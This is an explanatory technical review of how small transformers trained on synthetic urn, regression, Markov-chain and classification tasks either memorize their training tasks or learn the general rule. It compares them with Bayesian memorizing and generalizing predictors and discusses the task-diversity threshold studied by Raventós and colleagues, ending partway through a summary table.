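# Memorization and generalization in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks

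## Training a small transformer on a finite set of tasks

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It can do well on its training examples either by memorizing what appeared in training or by learning the rule that produced it. These are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody can list everything the training text contained. Researchers therefore also train very small transformers on artificial problems, such as guessing the colour of the next ball from an urn. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages of this approach: the experimenter controls the training data exactly, already has a method that solves the problem, and can check every answer.

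Each of these toy problems is a family of tasks. In the urn problem, each task is one urn with its own mix of colours, and the family is all possible urns. A transformer trained on a limited number of urns may memorize those urns or learn to handle any urn. The outcome depends on how many tasks it trains on, how much data it gets and how long it trains.

### How a transformer predicts

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. It takes in a sequence of items, such as words, colours or numbers, and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). Attention then compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions and brings in information from the ones that match. A feedforward layer, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the result. Attention and the feedforward layer together form one layer of the network, and a transformer can stack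 several of these. A last step converts the final vector into a prediction of the next item, usually a probability for each possible item.

The transformers in this research have few layers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), for example, uses a transformer with two layers and vectors of 64 numbers.

Training means adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. A loss function scores every prediction. For ball colours, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the colour drawn, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. For numerical answers, it is usually the squared error. After each batch of sequences, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and each update is a training step. The network typically predicts at every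 position, so a sequence of 128 balls contains 128 prediction problems, from the first, with no earlier draws, to the last, with 127.

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still adapt because its predictions depend on the input sequence. A language model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will usually supply the French. Brown and colleagues named this in-context learning in 2020, when they released the language model GPT-3. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (a 2025 theory paper) defines it as making reliable predictions for new tasks without updating the model. In-weights learning, the older and more ordinary kind, draws the answer from associations stored in the weights during training.

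Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested in-context learning and in-weights learning separately in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their training sequences showed eight handwritten characters, each with its label, followed by a ninth for the network to label. To test in-context learning, they took two characters that had never appeared in training, assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, and showed four examples of each before the query, so the weights could not contain the answer. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but kept the queried character out of the context, so the network could answer only from its weights.

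In the urn experiments, even a network that has memorized a hundred urns has to read the sequence to work out which urn the balls are coming from. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) counts any use of the context that improves predictions as in-context learning, so by that definition a network that memorizes its tasks also learns in context. Other authors use the term only for the ability to solve new tasks. Because of this difference in terminology, some papers seem to contradict each other when they do not.

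### The common design

Before training, the experimenter draws K urns at random from the family, with every mix of colours equally likely, and keeps this set fixed. To make each training sequence, the experimenter picks one of the K urns at random and draws balls from it, putting each ball back before the next draw. The network receives the colours in order but isn't told which urn they came from. Wurgaft and colleagues used between 4 and 4,096 urns, 8 to 16 colours and 128 to 320 draws per sequence. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies the same problem as a model of text, where the urns are topics and the balls are words.

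Other task families are built in nearly the same way. In linear regression, a task is a list of d hidden coefficients, and a sequence consists of inputs paired with the noisy outputs those coefficients produce. For Markov chains, a task is a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and a sequence is one walk through the states. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses modular arithmetic. Each task is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the network has to work out z, the remainder when ax + by is divided by p, from examples of x, y and z. Classification differs slightly because, in the version Wurgaft and colleagues used, a task is a single item with its label, and one sequence mixes many tasks.

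After training, the experimenter tests the model on seen tasks and on new tasks. The seen-task test uses new sequences from the same K urns, and the new-task test uses sequences from urns drawn afresh from the family.

A made-up case with K = 2 shows why both are necessary. One urn is 80% red, 10% blue and 10% green. The other is 10% red, 80% blue and 10% green. Suppose a network has stored both urns perfectly. Two red balls in a row are 64 times more likely from the first urn than from the second, so after just two draws the network can estimate the chance of another red at about 79%, close to the first urn's true 80%. If a network only counts colours, its estimate has to reflect the possibility that the two reds were luck, so it predicts seen tasks less accurately than the network that stored them.

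If a new urn is 80% green, the network with the two stored urns still gives green a probability of 10%, even after a hundred mostly green draws, because green makes up 10% of both stored urns. The counting network soon gets close to 80%. Real networks can fail this badly. Cagnetta and Christensen trained a one-layer transformer on 32 topics with a vocabulary of 64 words, and its loss on new topics stayed higher than if it had given every word the same probability.

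The training loss does not show whether a network has memorized its K training tasks or learned to generalize to new ones. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which analyses a simplified network, the training loss fell steadily with both 10 and 100 tasks, but the test loss rose with 10 tasks and fell with 100. The usual precaution of testing on held-back examples would also miss the problem if those sequences came from the same K tasks, because a network that had memorized the tasks would still do well on them.

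### Tasks, sequences, and sequences per task

"More data" can mean several things in these experiments, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. K is the number of different tasks, also called task diversity. N is the total number of training sequences. N/K is the average number of sequences that each task supplies. (Papers do not agree on letters: the number of tasks is M in some, D or T in others.)

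Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained their standard model for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences in each step. That gives N = 128 million. If K is 16,384, each task supplies about 7,800 of them. The arithmetic for other values of K looks like this:

| Tasks (K) | Sequences (N) | Sequences per task (N/K) |
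|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 million | 2 million |
| 1,024 | 128 million | 125,000 |
| 16,384 | 128 million | about 7,800 |
| 16,384 | 256 million | about 15,600 |
| 1,048,576 | 128 million | about 120 |

Raising the number of tasks K while holding N fixed also lowers N/K, so if the network then generalizes better, the cause could be either the greater variety of tasks or the reduced exposure to each one. Meng and colleagues point out that when the number of tasks changes, one can keep either the training steps or the examples per task the same, but not both. They kept the steps the same because they thought a difference in total training would confound the comparison more. Their models trained for 20,000 steps whether they had one task to learn or sixteen.

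Varying these quantities one at a time separates their effects. Raventós and colleagues did this by doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences per step at each value of K, which raises N/K, the number of sequences per task, without changing the number of tasks. They also varied the batch size while keeping the total number of sequences fixed. Models trained on 128 sequences per step for a million steps, 256 for 500,000 steps and 512 for 250,000 steps behaved the same at every number of tasks the researchers tried. So within that range, the batch size and the number of steps mattered only because they determined the number of sequences per task.

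Chan and colleagues had a similar concern about their handwritten characters, since a network trained on 1,600 characters is shown each one less often than a network trained on 100. They compared networks after equal numbers of exposures per character. The network trained on 1,600 was still much slower to store the labels in its weights, so less frequent exposure cannot fully explain the slower learning in their experiment.

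### Fresh sequences and reused ones

Raventós and colleagues repeated tasks during training, but generated each sequence with new inputs and new noise and used it only once. Wurgaft and colleagues also repeated tasks and generated sequences during training. With 8 colours and 128 draws, there are more than 10<sup>115</sup> possible sequences, so in practice none comes up twice.

Because each training sequence is new, doubling the number of steps also doubles the number of sequences, so an experiment of this kind cannot separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. The network also gains nothing from memorizing individual sequences, because it will not see them again, but it can memorize the tasks. Gibson and colleagues point out that a network trained on Markov chains can identify which of the K chains produced a sequence it has never seen, and retrieve that chain's probabilities.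 This differs from the everyday sense of memorization, in which a language model recites a passage of a book.

Other experiments fix the training examples in advance. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses networks trained on a list of N sequences drawn from a finite pool of tasks. A network can go over a short list many times, so the size of the list and the amount of training become separate choices. N could then mean either the number of different sequences or the number of presentations, which are no longer equal.

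In the extreme case, the training data contain no rule to learn. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) repeatedly trained transformers on a fixed set of 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits each, showing some sequences far more often than others. Their 12-layer models trained for 200,000 steps on 256 sequences each, or about 51 million presentations. Earlier random bits carry no information about the next one, so a network can predict these bits only if it has stored them.

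Modular arithmetic, in its simplest form, lies in between. Addition modulo 97 has 9,409 possible input pairs, few enough to train on some of them repeatedly and test on the rest. The answers follow a rule, but a network can get every training example right without learning it. In this setting, researchers discovered grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and generalizes only much later. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) studies the same shift in networks made only of feedforward layers, so attention is not necessary for it.

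### Why learn the general rule at all?

When a model trains on fresh sequences from K frozen tasks, storing the tasks lowers its training loss, because picking the right urn from a known list is easier than estimating an unknown urn from scratch. Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that the number of draws needed to identify the right urn grows only with the logarithm of K, so 4,096 urns take roughly twice as many draws as 64. Once the urn is identified, almost no error remains. Estimating the proportions of an unknown urn is slower, with the error shrinking only in proportion to one over the number of draws.

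Every training sequence comes from one of the K tasks, so the predictor with the lowest possible training loss is the one that has memorized all K tasks and treats every sequence as coming from one of them. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) write that, given this objective, it "would seem hopeless" for a network to work out a task that was not in training. They call it "rather paradoxical" that networks do so anyway. Cagnetta and Christensen add that a network with enough capacity and good enough optimization must eventually reach the memorized solution if data and training time are unlimited.

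Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on a large enough finite number of tasks predicted almost exactly as the general rule would, on both new and seen tasks, even though solutions with a lower training loss existed. As the number of training tasks, K, grows, the stored tasks cover more of the family, so storing them and using the general rule lead to similar predictions, and storage lowers the loss by less. But the transformers switched to the general rule at values of K where storage would still have given a clearly lower training loss.

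Some networks may be too small to store all their training tasks, but Wurgaft and colleagues observe that this would not explain why they learn the rule that is right for the whole family of tasks. A network with too little capacity could fail in many other ways, for instance by keeping an imprecise or partial record of its tasks. They also note that some networks learn the general rule first and later lose it to memorization as training continues, so these networks evidently had room to store the tasks all along.

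## Two ideal predictors as yardsticks

Researchers compare a network's predictions with those of two ideal predictors to find out whether it has memorized its K training tasks or learned the general rule. The memorizing predictor, M, makes the best possible predictions for someone who knows the K training tasks and believes that no others exist. The generalizing predictor, G, makes the best possible predictions for someone who knows only how the experimenter draws tasks. Both are formulas, so researchers can calculate their predictions for any sequence and check which one the network matches more closely.

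### One rule, two priors

Both predictors apply Bayes' rule. They start from a prior, which gives every possible task a weight before any data are seen. After each observation, they multiply each task's weight by the probability that the task gave to that observation, then rescale the weights to add up to one. These new weights are the posterior. To predict the next item, they average the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive distribution.

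M and G differ only in their priors. M's prior gives each of the K training tasks a weight of 1/K and every other task a weight of zero. G's prior is the distribution from which the experimenter drew the K tasks, such as one in which every mix of colours is equally likely.

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) shows why no predictor can beat the posterior predictive distribution on average when the prior matches the source of the sequences. Any predictor's expected log loss equals the loss of the posterior predictive distribution plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. M is therefore the best predictor on seen tasks, and G is the best on new ones. For numerical answers scored by squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean,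 as Raventós and colleagues derive.

### Urns: stored proportions or counts

Suppose a sequence so far has n draws, of which n<sub>c</sub> were of colour c, and there are d colours in all. Write p<sub>i</sub>(c) for the share of colour c in stored urn i. The probability of the draws under urn i is

L<sub>i</sub> = the product, over all colours c, of p<sub>i</sub>(c) raised to the power n<sub>c</sub>

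and the two predictions for the next ball are

M(c) = Σ<sub>i</sub> L<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(c) / Σ<sub>i</sub> L<sub>i</sub>

G(c) = (n<sub>c</sub> + 1) / (n + d)

M is a weighted average of the stored urns, with the most weight on the urns that best explain the draws. G is the observed share of each colour after adding one imaginary ball of every colour. These extra balls, or pseudo-counts, come from the uniform prior, and they keep a colour that has not yet turned up from getting probability zero. (The appendix of Wurgaft and colleagues prints the denominator of G as the sequence length alone, but then the probabilities would add up to more than one.)

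Suppose there are two stored urns, one 20% red and one 80% red, with the rest blue, and the first four draws are three red and one blue. This sequence has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under the 80% urn and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 under the 20% urn, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the 80% urn. For the next draw, M predicts red with probability (16 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 17 = 0.765, and G predicts red with probability (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.667.

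The table continues the comparison of the two predictors, first on the stored 80% urn and then on a new urn that is 60% red. The extra loss is the KL divergence from the urn's true proportions, in nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

| True urn | Draws so far | M: chance of red | G: chance of red | Extra loss of M | Extra loss of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% red (stored) | none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
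| 80% red (stored) | 3 red, 1 blue | 0.765 | 0.667 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| 80% red (stored) | 8 red, 2 blue | 0.800 | 0.750 | under 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 80% red (stored) | 80 red, 20 blue | 0.800 | 0.794 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 60% red (new) | 6 red, 4 blue | 0.765 | 0.583 | 0.067 | 0.001 |
| 60% red (new) | 60 red, 40 blue | 0.800 | 0.598 | 0.105 | under 0.001 |

On the stored urn, M has its largest advantage after a handful of draws, and after a hundred M and G are almost level.

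On a seen task, M's total loss is also at most log K higher than that of a predictor that knew the urn from the start. This is because M gives a whole sequence the average of the probabilities that the K urns give it, which is at least 1/K of the probability the true urn gives it. The limit is one bit (about 0.69 nats) for two urns and 12 bits for 4,096, however long the sequence. G's total excess loss has no such limit, because its excess loss per draw shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of draws, so the sum keeps growing as the sequence gets longer.

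Feder and Urbanke measured how much a stored list improves prediction, using these two proportions as the biases of two coins. Over 256 predictions on coins from the list, the Bayesian predictor that knew the two biases lost 2.290 bits less than the one with a uniform prior. They also trained one transformer on the two biases and another on a new bias drawn for each sequence. The losses of the two transformers differed by 2.293 bits.

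### What goes wrong for M on a new task

On the new urn, M's predictions get worse with more draws. With these two stored urns, its prediction depends only on how many more reds than blues have appeared, so six reds in ten draws and three reds in four draws both give 0.765. After 60 reds in 100 draws the lead is 20, and the odds for the 80% urn are 4<sup>20</sup>, about a trillion to one. M therefore predicts red with probability close to 0.8, although the new urn is 60% red. Its expected excess loss is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105 nats per draw, compared with 0.020 for a predictor that ignores the draws and always answers 50%.

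*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (a 2025 theory paper) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task as the context grows, under conditions that include the prior giving the true task some weight. M meets that condition only for the K stored tasks. For any other task, its posterior still concentrates, but on the stored task that fits best.

The gap between M and G narrows as K grows, because M averages over K urns sampled from the family and G averages over the whole family. After 60 reds in 100 draws, the plausible urns lie roughly between 50% and 70% red. About two of 10 stored urns fall in that range, compared with about 200 of 1,000, which is enough to bring M's weighted average close to G's 0.598. A longer sequence narrows the plausible range, so M needs more stored urns to have as many within it.

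The number of coordinates matters even more. Ten tasks can cover one coordinate in steps of a tenth, but the same spacing in eight coordinates takes a hundred million. Raventós and colleagues found this effect in regression. With about a million stored tasks, the predictions of M and G on new tasks drew further apart as the dimension rose from 8 to 32. Turnbull and Simon attribute the convergence at fixed dimension to the statistics of the stored tasks. By chance, a small random sample of Gaussian tasks is skewed and has more spread in some directions than in others. These irregularities shrink as K grows, which reduces the information available to M but not to G.

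### The same pair in regression

In linear regression, each task has a vector w of d coefficients, and an input x has the output y = w·x + noise. The noise has variance σ², and the coefficients are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Both predictors estimate w from the examples so far and take its dot product with the new input.

M, which the regression literature calls dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), again averages over what it has stored:

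w<sub>M</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>, with a<sub>i</sub> proportional to exp(−Σ<sub>j</sub> (y<sub>j</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>)² / 2σ²)

The weights a<sub>i</sub> add up to one. A stored vector that misses the outputs by much more than the noise would explain gets almost no weight. G is ridge regression:

w<sub>G</sub> = (XᵀX + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup> Xᵀy

Here X is the table of inputs, one per row, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. The term pulls the estimate towards zero, the mean of the prior, just as the imaginary balls pull the urn estimate towards equal shares. *From Approximation to Emergence* (a 2026 theory of deep learning) explains that noisier data strengthen the pull and a wider prior weakens it. Before the first example, w<sub>G</sub> is zero and w<sub>M</sub> is the average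 of the stored vectors.

A case with one coordinate and one example shows the difference. Suppose the stored coefficients are −1 and +1, σ² is 0.25, and input 1 came with output 0.5. Ridge estimates the coefficient as 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40. dMMSE weights +1 over −1 in the ratio exp(−0.5) to exp(−4.5), or about 55 to 1, so its estimate is 0.96, which is close to the stored coefficient +1 even though the observed output was only 0.5.

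A Markov chain works like a set of urns, one for each state. If every row of the transition table is equally likely beforehand, G predicts a move from state a to state b with probability (n<sub>ab</sub> + 1) / (n<sub>a</sub> + d), where n<sub>ab</sub> counts the moves from a to b so far, n<sub>a</sub> counts all moves out of a, and d is the number of states. M weights each stored chain by the probability that chain gives to the whole walk.

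### Memorizing with and without the context

For urns, regression and Markov chains, M needs the context to identify a stored task. Gibson and colleagues point out that this shortcut requires the network to hold all K transition tables in its weights. Each of their chains has ten states and therefore 90 free probabilities, so the network must store 90,000 numbers for 1,000 chains. A network that counts transitions doesn't need to store these numbers.

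Classification is different. Wurgaft and colleagues represent each item by a vector w<sub>i</sub> and give it a label of 0 or 1. The network receives a series of labelled items, all slightly distorted by noise, and then a query q, which is a fresh noisy copy of one of them. M compares the query with the K stored items and G compares it with the items x<sub>j</sub> in the context. Both then take a weighted vote of the labels. At the noise level in their experiments, the weights are proportional to

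M: exp(−1.5 d ‖q − 0.82 w<sub>i</sub>‖²) for each stored item i

G: exp(−0.9 d ‖q − 0.67 x<sub>j</sub>‖²) for each context item j

where ‖…‖ is the length of a vector. M's weights fall off faster with distance because it compares a noisy query with clean originals, whereas G compares two noisy copies. With a new item, G can still copy the label from the context, and M returns the label of whichever stored items look similar.

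M's formula for classification uses only the query from the context. Someone who had memorized all K items could do better, because the query always repeats an item from the context, so the context rules out most of the list. This version of M therefore describes pure lookup in the weights, and its predictions on seen items are somewhat worse than the best possible.

The meaning of "in-context learning" varies between papers. In classification, it means G, and M is what Chan and colleagues called in-weights learning. If a paper about labelled items reports that in-context learning disappeared during training, the network stopped copying labels from the context. In the urn setting, the corresponding change is from G to M, but the network still reads every ball, so by the broad definition of Wurgaft and colleagues it is still learning in context. It is safer to ask which of the two predictors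 a network resembles.

### Placing a network between M and G

Wurgaft and colleagues put that resemblance into one number, the relative distance. Let f be the trained network and let D be the average difference between two sets of predictions:

relative distance = ½ × (1 + [D(f, G) − D(f, M)] / D(G, M))

The result is 0 if the network predicts exactly as G does and 1 if it predicts exactly as M does. For regression, D is the mean squared difference. For urns and classification, D is the KL divergence averaged over both directions, because KL divergence is not symmetric.

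With squared differences, the measure has a simple geometric meaning. If each predictor is a point whose coordinates are its predictions on all the test sequences, the relative distance is the position of the point nearest to the network on the line through G and M, with G at 0 and M at 1. For a network that mixes the two, with weight 0.3 on M and 0.7 on G, it is exactly 0.3. The relative distance does not measure how far the network is from the line.

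A network that follows neither predictor can therefore get a misleading score. For example, after 60 reds in 100 draws from the new urn, M predicts 0.80 and G predicts 0.598. A network that always answers 0.50 has a relative distance of −0.49, using squared differences. Wurgaft and colleagues clip values to the range from 0 to 1, so this network would score 0, the same as a perfect generalizer. A network equally far from M and G scores 0.5, whether its predictions are nearly right or very wrong.

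They acknowledge this problem, which occurs early in regression training, when a network may give the same answer whatever the context. To address it, they build the mixture of M and G that the relative distance implies and measure the error between its predictions and the network's. They apply their theory only once that error has dropped close to its minimum. They also report the network's absolute distances to M and G.

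Two ideal predictors can also be too few. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues use four, because a network can memorize or generalize from the frequencies of single states as well as from transitions. A measure with only the two transition-based predictors would not account for a network that counts single states. Turnbull and Simon raise a more basic difficulty for regression. They write M as a sum of increasingly complicated terms and show that G is approximately the sum of the first few. A network that learns the terms in order has some of the later ones in full and others not at all, while a mixture of M and G would contain all the later terms at the same reduced strength. Both could have the same relative distance, such as 0.3.

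Raventós and colleagues tested one such intermediate predictor. They replaced each stored regression vector with a narrow Gaussian distribution around it, as if the network had stored its tasks only roughly, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. With 8,192 or more training tasks, their transformers still did better on new tasks than this blurred version of M, so imprecise storage alone does not explain their performance.

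The measure also becomes unreliable when M and G nearly coincide, because it divides by the distance between them. Suppose K is large, M predicts 0.600 and G predicts 0.598. A network that answers 0.604 scores 1, and one that answers 0.594 scores 0, although neither error would matter in practice. Long sequences from seen tasks cause the same problem even with few tasks. After 80 reds in 100 draws from the stored urn, for example, M and G differ by only 0.006. They differ far more on new tasks. Gibson and colleagues average over seen and new tasks in equal parts. They found that at large K a network could resemble two of their predictors at once, because both gave every state nearly the same probability.

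Relative and absolute distances can move in opposite directions. In some of Wurgaft and colleagues' regression runs, the network got closer to both predictors during training but approached M faster, so the relative distance rose towards M while the absolute distance to G was still falling. Raventós and colleagues tracked the absolute distances and took the fall as a sign that such networks would keep generalizing. The two groups disagree about what further training would do, partly because they measure different things.

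### Is G "non-Bayesian"?

They also disagree about the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues used the phrase "non-Bayesian in-context learning" in their title. They were arguing against a 2021 proposal by Xie and colleagues that a language model learns in context by inferring which of the concepts in its training data produced the prompt. In the regression setting, this would make a network behave like M, whose prior is the training distribution. Because their networks matched ridge regression instead once K was large enough, Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning.

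Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when the prior covers all Gaussian tasks. They also treat training itself as Bayesian inference, with a prior that favours simple predictors. On this view, G can be the right predictor for a network to learn even though M has the lower training loss.

The disagreement is about which priors should count, not about the mathematics. Raventós and colleagues write that ridge corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but their claim concerns the prior given by the K training tasks. Fixing the prior in advance from the training data lets an experiment refute the claim that the network is Bayesian, and theirs did. If any prior is allowed, nearly every sensible predictor is Bayesian under one of them, so the label explains little until someone says where the prior comes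 from. The network saw only K samples from the Gaussian distribution, so any match to a Gaussian prior would need explaining. Wurgaft and colleagues offer the simplicity of G as the explanation, and their account depends on how well that predicts the behaviour of networks.

Other papers that call in-context learning Bayesian often study a case where the conflict does not arise. When Feder and Urbanke draw a new bias for every training sequence, the training distribution and the full family are the same, so G is the Bayesian predictor under any definition. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a transformer with a Bayes predictor that weighs several families of tasks, each with a closed-form update like ridge regression's, and finds that the transformer reproduces the predictor's behaviour. Neither result contradicts what Raventós and colleagues found with a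 fixed list of tasks.

One test of whether a predictor is Bayesian does not require agreement about the prior. When the order of the draws does not matter, a Bayesian's forecast after the next draw should, on average, equal the current one. After three reds and a blue, M predicts red at 0.765. Another red would raise this to 0.791 and a blue would lower it to 0.680. Weighted by M's current probabilities of red and blue, 0.765 and 0.235, these average 0.765, so M passes. G passes too. Falck and colleagues, whose work Feder and Urbanke discuss, applied a condition of this kind to large language models and found violations. A mixture with fixed equal weights on M and G also fails, but narrowly, because its forecast is 0.7157 now and 0.7165 on average after one more draw. To pass, it would have to shift its weights between M and G as balls are drawn.

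## Linear regression experiments that vary the number and spread of tasks

Raventós and colleagues measured how many tasks a transformer must train on before its predictions stop matching dMMSE, the memorizing predictor for regression, and start matching ridge, the generalizing one. They found that more data makes the network memorize more exactly when there are few tasks, but brings it closer to the general rule when there are enough. Later experiments used other networks, varied how similar the tasks are, and mixed several kinds of problem in one training run.

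### The task diversity threshold

Each task in their standard experiment is a list of 8 coefficients drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Each sequence contains 16 examples of one task. The output noise has variance 0.25, about 3% of the variance the coefficients produce.

The base model has 8 layers and vectors of 128 numbers, while a small model has 4 layers and vectors of 64. Both have two attention heads per layer, which compute attention in parallel.

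The researchers first trained a separate base model for each number of tasks K, each on the same 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, the models' loss on seen tasks almost equalled that of dMMSE, but they did badly on new tasks. As K increased beyond 64, their loss gradually rose above that of dMMSE on seen tasks and fell towards that of ridge regression on new tasks.

Because the total number of training sequences was fixed, however, the networks with more tasks trained on fewer sequences from each task and may not have trained long enough to memorize them. If so, training on more sequences per task should bring every network's predictions closer to dMMSE, whatever the value of K.

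To test this, Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of sequences per training step. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the network's predictions away from ridge. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge on both seen and new tasks. The task diversity threshold for the base model therefore lies between 16,384 (2<sup>14</sup>) and 32,768 (2<sup>15</sup>). To locate it more precisely, they plot the distance to ridge on new tasks against K for 256 and 512 sequences per step, and take the point where the two curves cross.

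The number of sequences per task cannot account for the reversal, as some arithmetic on their settings shows:

| Tasks (K) | Change in sequences per step | Change in sequences per task | Predictions move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 256 to 512 | 7,800 to 15,600 | away from ridge |
| 32,768 | 512 to 1,024 | 7,800 to 15,600 | towards ridge |

The two networks went through the same increase in exposure to each task and moved in opposite directions.

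Above the threshold, more data therefore moves the network towards ridge even though dMMSE would give it a lower training loss.

Raventós and colleagues call this a phase transition. More data moves networks below the threshold toward dMMSE and networks above it toward ridge, so the change from one to the other becomes steeper. Raventós and colleagues infer that it would become a sudden jump with unlimited sequences per task, but they are extrapolating from a few data sizes. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute what unlimited training would do, although they find the shift from memorizing to generalizing as K rises in all their own regression settings.

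### Checks against under-training

Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold as doubling the sequences per step. The researchers then trained the small model for much longer, since it needs less compute. Its threshold is lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and did not move when they trained it for 2 million steps at 512 sequences per step, which is eight times the standard amount of data.

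The long runs also tested whether the networks above the threshold were merely slow. With few tasks, the network first gets closer to ridge, then moves away again as it turns towards dMMSE. Let t* be the step at which it is closest to ridge. For up to 1,024 tasks, t* grew in proportion to K<sup>0.47</sup>, so four times as many tasks delayed the turn by a factor of about 1.9. With more than 1,024 tasks, the distance to ridge kept falling until the run ended at 2 million steps. If these networks were following the same path more slowly, they should have turned before then, according to the curve.

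Above the threshold, the networks also learned at nearly the same pace as one given a new task with every sequence, and they ended up about as accurate.

This is good evidence against simple under-training, though not proof. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, fell steadily to zero over the second part of every run, so a network that was going to drift back towards memorization late in training would have been less and less able to do so. The break in the curve also comes at slightly fewer tasks than the threshold, so the two signs of a transition do not coincide exactly.

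The researchers also tested tasks between pairs of training tasks. They moved gradually from one coefficient vector to the other, keeping the vector's length at the average of the two endpoints' lengths. The midpoint is usually far from every training task. With 32 training tasks, the network matched dMMSE along the whole path. With 1,024, it beat dMMSE at the midpoint but did worse than ridge. With 32,768, it matched ridge there. dMMSE did badly at the midpoint in all three cases, so the network's success doesn't come from having stored tasks close enough together to cover the gaps.

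Nor does it come from storing the tasks imprecisely, since the networks also beat the blurred version of dMMSE described earlier.

Raventós and colleagues also compared the networks' weights. Averaging the weights of two trained networks often produces a network that works about as well as they do if they have found essentially the same solution, but usually one that works badly if they have not. The loss barrier measures this as the loss of the averaged network minus the average loss of the two originals. For each K, they trained four small models that shared their starting weights, inputs and noise, and differed only in which tasks they saw. They then paired each with models trained on unlimited tasks.

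The barrier was small for networks trained on about 8,192 tasks or more. With fewer tasks, it was large and the weights were further apart. Networks trained on many tasks therefore seem to reach the same region of solutions as networks that never see a task twice. But 8,192 is at least twice the small model's threshold. So a model trained on 4,096 tasks already moves towards ridge regression with more data, even though a barrier still separates it from the unlimited-task solution.

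The general rule that the networks learn also depends on the family of tasks. One experiment drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which produces more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is then no longer the best predictor for new tasks, so the researchers compared the networks with one trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. The threshold was again between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and above it, more data improved the predictions on new tasks.

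### What moves the threshold

The threshold for regression in 8 dimensions depends on the network, the training method and how the threshold is defined.

Dimension has the most regular effect on the threshold, which rises roughly in proportion to it. Raventós and colleagues trained a larger model, with 12 layers and vectors of 256 numbers, on tasks with 8, 16 and 32 coefficients. They made each sequence twice as long as the number of coefficients and raised the noise in proportion to the signal. The threshold was roughly 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 tasks, or about 2,000 tasks per coefficient. These estimates are coarse because K rises in powers of two, but the growth is far slower than the exponential growth needed to cover the whole space of tasks. The simplified network in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* also requires more tasks at larger dimensions to reach comparable performance.

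Weight decay is a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages solutions that need large weights. When Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell consistently. But networks past the threshold also matched ridge regression less closely, so a lower threshold does not necessarily mean better generalization. The researchers take the drop in the threshold as a hint that ordinary training, without weight decay, has some hidden bias that works in the same way.

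Bigger networks tend to have higher thresholds, up to a point. Adding layers to the small model or widening its vectors raised the threshold, as one would expect if extra capacity helps a network memorize more tasks, but widening the base model made no difference.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), repeated the experiment with a shallower and wider network, and found that the change from dMMSE-like to ridge-like behavior came at a very different number of tasks. Their transformer has 2 layers, vectors of 512 numbers and 2.65 million weights. The tasks again had 8 coefficients, and the sequences again had 16 examples. Each network saw about 154 million sequences, close to the 128 million of the original. With up to 128 tasks, the trained networks behaved like dMMSE. With 182 or 256 tasks, they ended up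 in between, and their loss was still falling very slowly. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge.

| Network | Coefficients per task | Threshold (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, 4 layers, width 64 | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Raventós and colleagues, 8 layers, width 128 | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers, width 256 | 8 | about 16,384 |
| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers, width 256 | 16 | about 32,768 |
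| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers, width 256 | 32 | about 65,536 |
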